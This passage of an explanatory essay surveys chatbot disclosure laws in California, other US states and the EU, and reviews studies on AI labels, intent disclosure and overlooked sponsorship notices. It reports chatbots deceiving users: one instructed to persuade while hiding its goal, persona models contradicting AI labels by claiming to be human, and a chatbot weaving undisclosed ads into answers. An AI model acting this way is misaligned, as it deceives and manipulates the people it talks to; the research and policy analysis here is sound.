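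California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, repeals these rules for minors and replaces them with much more detailed duties, most of which start in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators that admit children will have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off memory of past conversations by default. The law therefore relies less on disclosure to children than the old rules did, and more on changing how companion chatbots behave.

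An operator will also have to determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. SB 243 protected minors only when the operator knew their age, which gave companies a reason not to find out. Age checks raise a new form of Lamo and Calo's worry, since an adult may have to identify herself to talk to a machine. Draft regulations expected to set the standard for websites would permit facial analysis and government identification, but also cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

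### A right to reach a human

From January 2027, California's newest rule will bar companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from representing a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the company must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, in the same medium as the conversation. A phone bot would therefore have to say so aloud, rather than rely on a label that callers can't see.

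The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), also gives customers a way to ask for a person during business hours. The company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 1609* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The disclosure is clearly useful to these customers, because they can ask for a person as soon as they hear it. Under the other laws, people who learn that they are talking to a bot may have no option but to hang up.

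The law has significant gaps. It exempts credit reporting agencies and hospitals' communications about care, appointments and bills. It also doesn't cover smaller companies, whose bots can be just as convincing. A separate California law from 2024 requires healthcare providers to tell patients when AI generated certain messages.

### Rules in other states

Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all of them require a clear notice that the user is communicating with an AI and a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

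The state laws differ most in which systems they cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska include any bot that simulates human conversation, while the other states generally include only bots with human-like features and a continuing relationship with the user. All of these states except Hawaii exempt bots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. A general-purpose assistant could therefore need a notice in Nebraska but not in a state where the law requires a continuing relationship.

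Some states require the notice only at the start of a conversation, while others require repeated or permanent notices. Washington also requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states impose this duty only for minors. A company can't meet such a duty just by putting a label on the screen, because the model may contradict the label, as the tests of models with personas showed.

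Some states have disclosure rules that cover more than companion chatbots. Cooley describes a Maine law, in force since September 2025, that covers any business whose chatbot a reasonable consumer might mistake for a person. Utah first required businesses to give notice at the start of every interaction, then narrowed the rule in 2025 to cases where a consumer asks or the interaction is high-risk. The narrower rule means fewer useless notices, but it relies more on consumers to ask, which they may not think to do.

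### The European Union's rule

The EU has adopted a rule close to the one California rejected. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of its AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The rule isn't limited to sales, elections or companionship, and nobody has to prove an intention to deceive.

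The disclosure requirement has an exception for cases where the system's nature would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances. A chat window on a site that sells access to a language model probably qualifies, but a natural-sounding voice on a clinic's phone line probably doesn't, especially if patients have always reached a receptionist there. The exception spares people some pointless notices, but it lets a company judge what its customers find obvious. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

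The draft EU AI Act places the disclosure duty on the provider that develops the system, while California's laws mostly regulate whoever uses or offers it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out that this partly answers the objection about anonymous speakers, since a regulator can examine a provider's design without identifying the person behind an account. It also asks whether developers should train a large model to disclose convincingly that it is a bot. If they don't, a provider that sells access to a model has to rely on its customers to keep the notice in place.

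Under the European Commission's guidance, AI agents should disclose both that they are AI and whom they act for. Suppose a shop owner's agent emails a supplier to negotiate a discount. The supplier gains little from learning only that the writer is an AI. If she also knows that it represents the shop, she knows whose interests it serves and whom to hold to any agreement.

The table compares when the main rules call for a notice and who can act if there isn't one.

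| Rule | When it calls for a notice | Who can act on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2018) | Someone uses a bot to deceive a person in order to win a sale or a vote | The Attorney General, under a separate law |
| California SB 243 (2025) | A reasonable person would mistake a companion chatbot for a human | Injured users |
| California AB 410 (failed) | A reasonable person could mistake any autonomous bot for a human | Public prosecutors |
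| California AB 1609 (2026) | A reasonable person is likely to mistake a large company's service chatbot for a human | Public prosecutors |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | A system interacts directly with people and its nature isn't obvious | National authorities |

### Which rules reach claims of ability

Every rule in the table concerns identity. A chatbot could open with "I'm an AI", then claim 25 years of experience as a neurosurgeon, and the notice would still satisfy these rules.

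A separate group of laws covers claims to professional status. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the twelve companion laws bar providers from letting a chatbot claim to be a mental health professional, and that at least eight other state laws deal only with mental health bots. Nevada bans AI systems that provide, or claim to provide, professional mental healthcare. Colorado extends its restrictions to other licensed occupations, including doctors, dietitians and attorneys. California addressed bots that claim to be doctors or therapists in separate legislation, AB 489.

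Such claims are a sensible place to start, because a regulator can judge them without measuring how good the advice is. No chatbot holds a medical licence, so a claim to hold one is false however well the model diagnoses.

But a chatbot can avoid every professional title and still do a professional's work badly. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested chatbots with tasks based on court opinions about unlicensed legal practice. It concluded that they practise law without a licence, in ways that could harm people who rely on them. It recommends that authorities use existing unlicensed-practice rules and consumer protection law, and suggests that the profession could set standards and certify chatbots.

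Certification would convey more about a chatbot's ability than a ban on professional titles. A tenant facing eviction already knows that a chatbot isn't a lawyer, but needs to know how often its advice on evictions is right. Banning chatbots from giving legal advice would protect her from bad answers but also deprive her of good ones, which could leave her worse off if she can't afford a lawyer.

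None of these disclosure laws requires a company to publish how often its system succeeds. Regulators have to use general advertising law against exaggerated performance claims, as California did with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". That law punishes false statements but doesn't require companies to disclose their systems' actual success rates.

### An AI label and a disclosure of intent

A week before the EU rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how a notice like the one it requires affects persuasion. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate their attitude to one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged at least two messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated their attitude again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that goal.

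About a third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The rest saw the same label, and their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the command to hide its goal.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
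| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the instructions halved the shift. People who saw them also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

The label changed nothing because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so even a perfect notice could have corrected only one or two people in a hundred. The EU's exception for obvious cases might well have covered this chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that a label adds little where people already recognise an AI, but it can't show what happens on a phone line where many callers believe they are talking to a nurse.

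It also can't show which part of the longer disclosure worked. All the participants had already learned that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, which strongly hinted at its purpose. The card added the precise method and the instruction to hide the goal, and people may have reacted mainly to the concealment. A campaign that openly told its chatbot to argue for a policy might see a much smaller loss.

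Being less persuaded doesn't necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate, either. If the chatbot's facts were right and relevant, people who discounted them may have ended up further from the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far attitudes moved, but not whether people got better at telling the chatbot's good arguments from its bad ones. Like a disclaimer that never varies, the card may have made them doubt everything equally.

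Even so, a disclosure of intent gives people useful information. Someone who knows that a chatbot is promoting one side can look for the arguments it left out. The EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a similar rule for persuasive AI. The rule would need enforcement, because people who saw the instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Given the choice, a campaign would keep its instructions private, or publish harmless ones and use others, so the researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

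### Notices that people overlook

Disclosure notices can fail because people overlook them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers and showed a sponsorship notice modelled on the one in Google's search results. Of the 60 participants who could have seen the notice, 29 neither noticed nor clicked on it, and only 4 clicked to find out more.

Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising during the conversation, and some were shocked. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it kept mentioning. They were reacting to the chatbot's replies, where a disclosure would also have been hardest to miss. The chatbot could have introduced each recommendation by saying that the brand had paid for it.

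In the persuasion experiment, by contrast, 97.8% of people shown the AI label remembered it. That figure slightly overstates how many noticed the label, since 29.5% of people shown no label also claimed to remember one. But even if everyone who missed the label had guessed at that rate, about 97% must have noticed it. The two studies' results probably differ because a card that appears before the chat is harder to overlook than a small notice beside an answer.

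Neither study shows whether people still read a banner after months of daily use. Someone who sees the same words every time she opens an app has no reason to keep reading them. An adult who has understood once that her companion is an AI doesn't need to learn it again, so ignoring that notice may do little harm. Ignoring it matters more when the notice changes, for example if the company begins to include advertisements, because she may miss the change.

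### Whether reminders can harm lonely users

The objection to repeated reminders is that they may hurt the people they are supposed to protect. A lonely user who knows that her companion is an AI learns nothing from the tenth reminder, but it may interrupt a conversation that comforts her and draw her attention to the fact that nobody is there. If it appears just after she has confided something painful, she could take it as a rejection. De Freitas and colleagues found that companions can relieve loneliness, which gives this objection some weight, since a reminder might reduce that relief.

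The argument is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on trials of the reminders these laws require. The persuasion experiment provides a little evidence against it, because the AI label changed people's warmth towards the chatbot by at most about 5 points on a 100-point scale. But those participants discussed policy for only a few minutes with a chatbot they had just met, and someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year could react very differently.

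Supporters of reminders can reply that people may know a fact without keeping it in mind. A teenager may correctly say that her AI companion is software and still arrange her evenings around its supposed feelings. She may also not know how long she has been talking, and a suggestion to take a break gives her that information.

California's three-hour interval is a poor basis for timing reminders. A child who chats for two and a half hours every evening would never receive one, while a child who spends a single afternoon on a story might get one in the middle of a scene. The app could instead base reminders on total weekly use, which is closer to what a worried parent would want to know.

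Lawmakers have mostly responded to such problems by limiting when notices appear and adding duties that don't depend on anyone reading them, such as the crisis procedures in all twelve companion laws. Oregon requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide what else a chatbot should do when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after it has referred her to a crisis service. A way to reach a trained person is more useful to her then than another reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

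For adults, Utah's law on mental health chatbots is a reasonable compromise. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before users first use it, when they return after more than seven days away, and whenever they ask. Regular users see few notices they haven't requested, and these come before a conversation instead of interrupting one.
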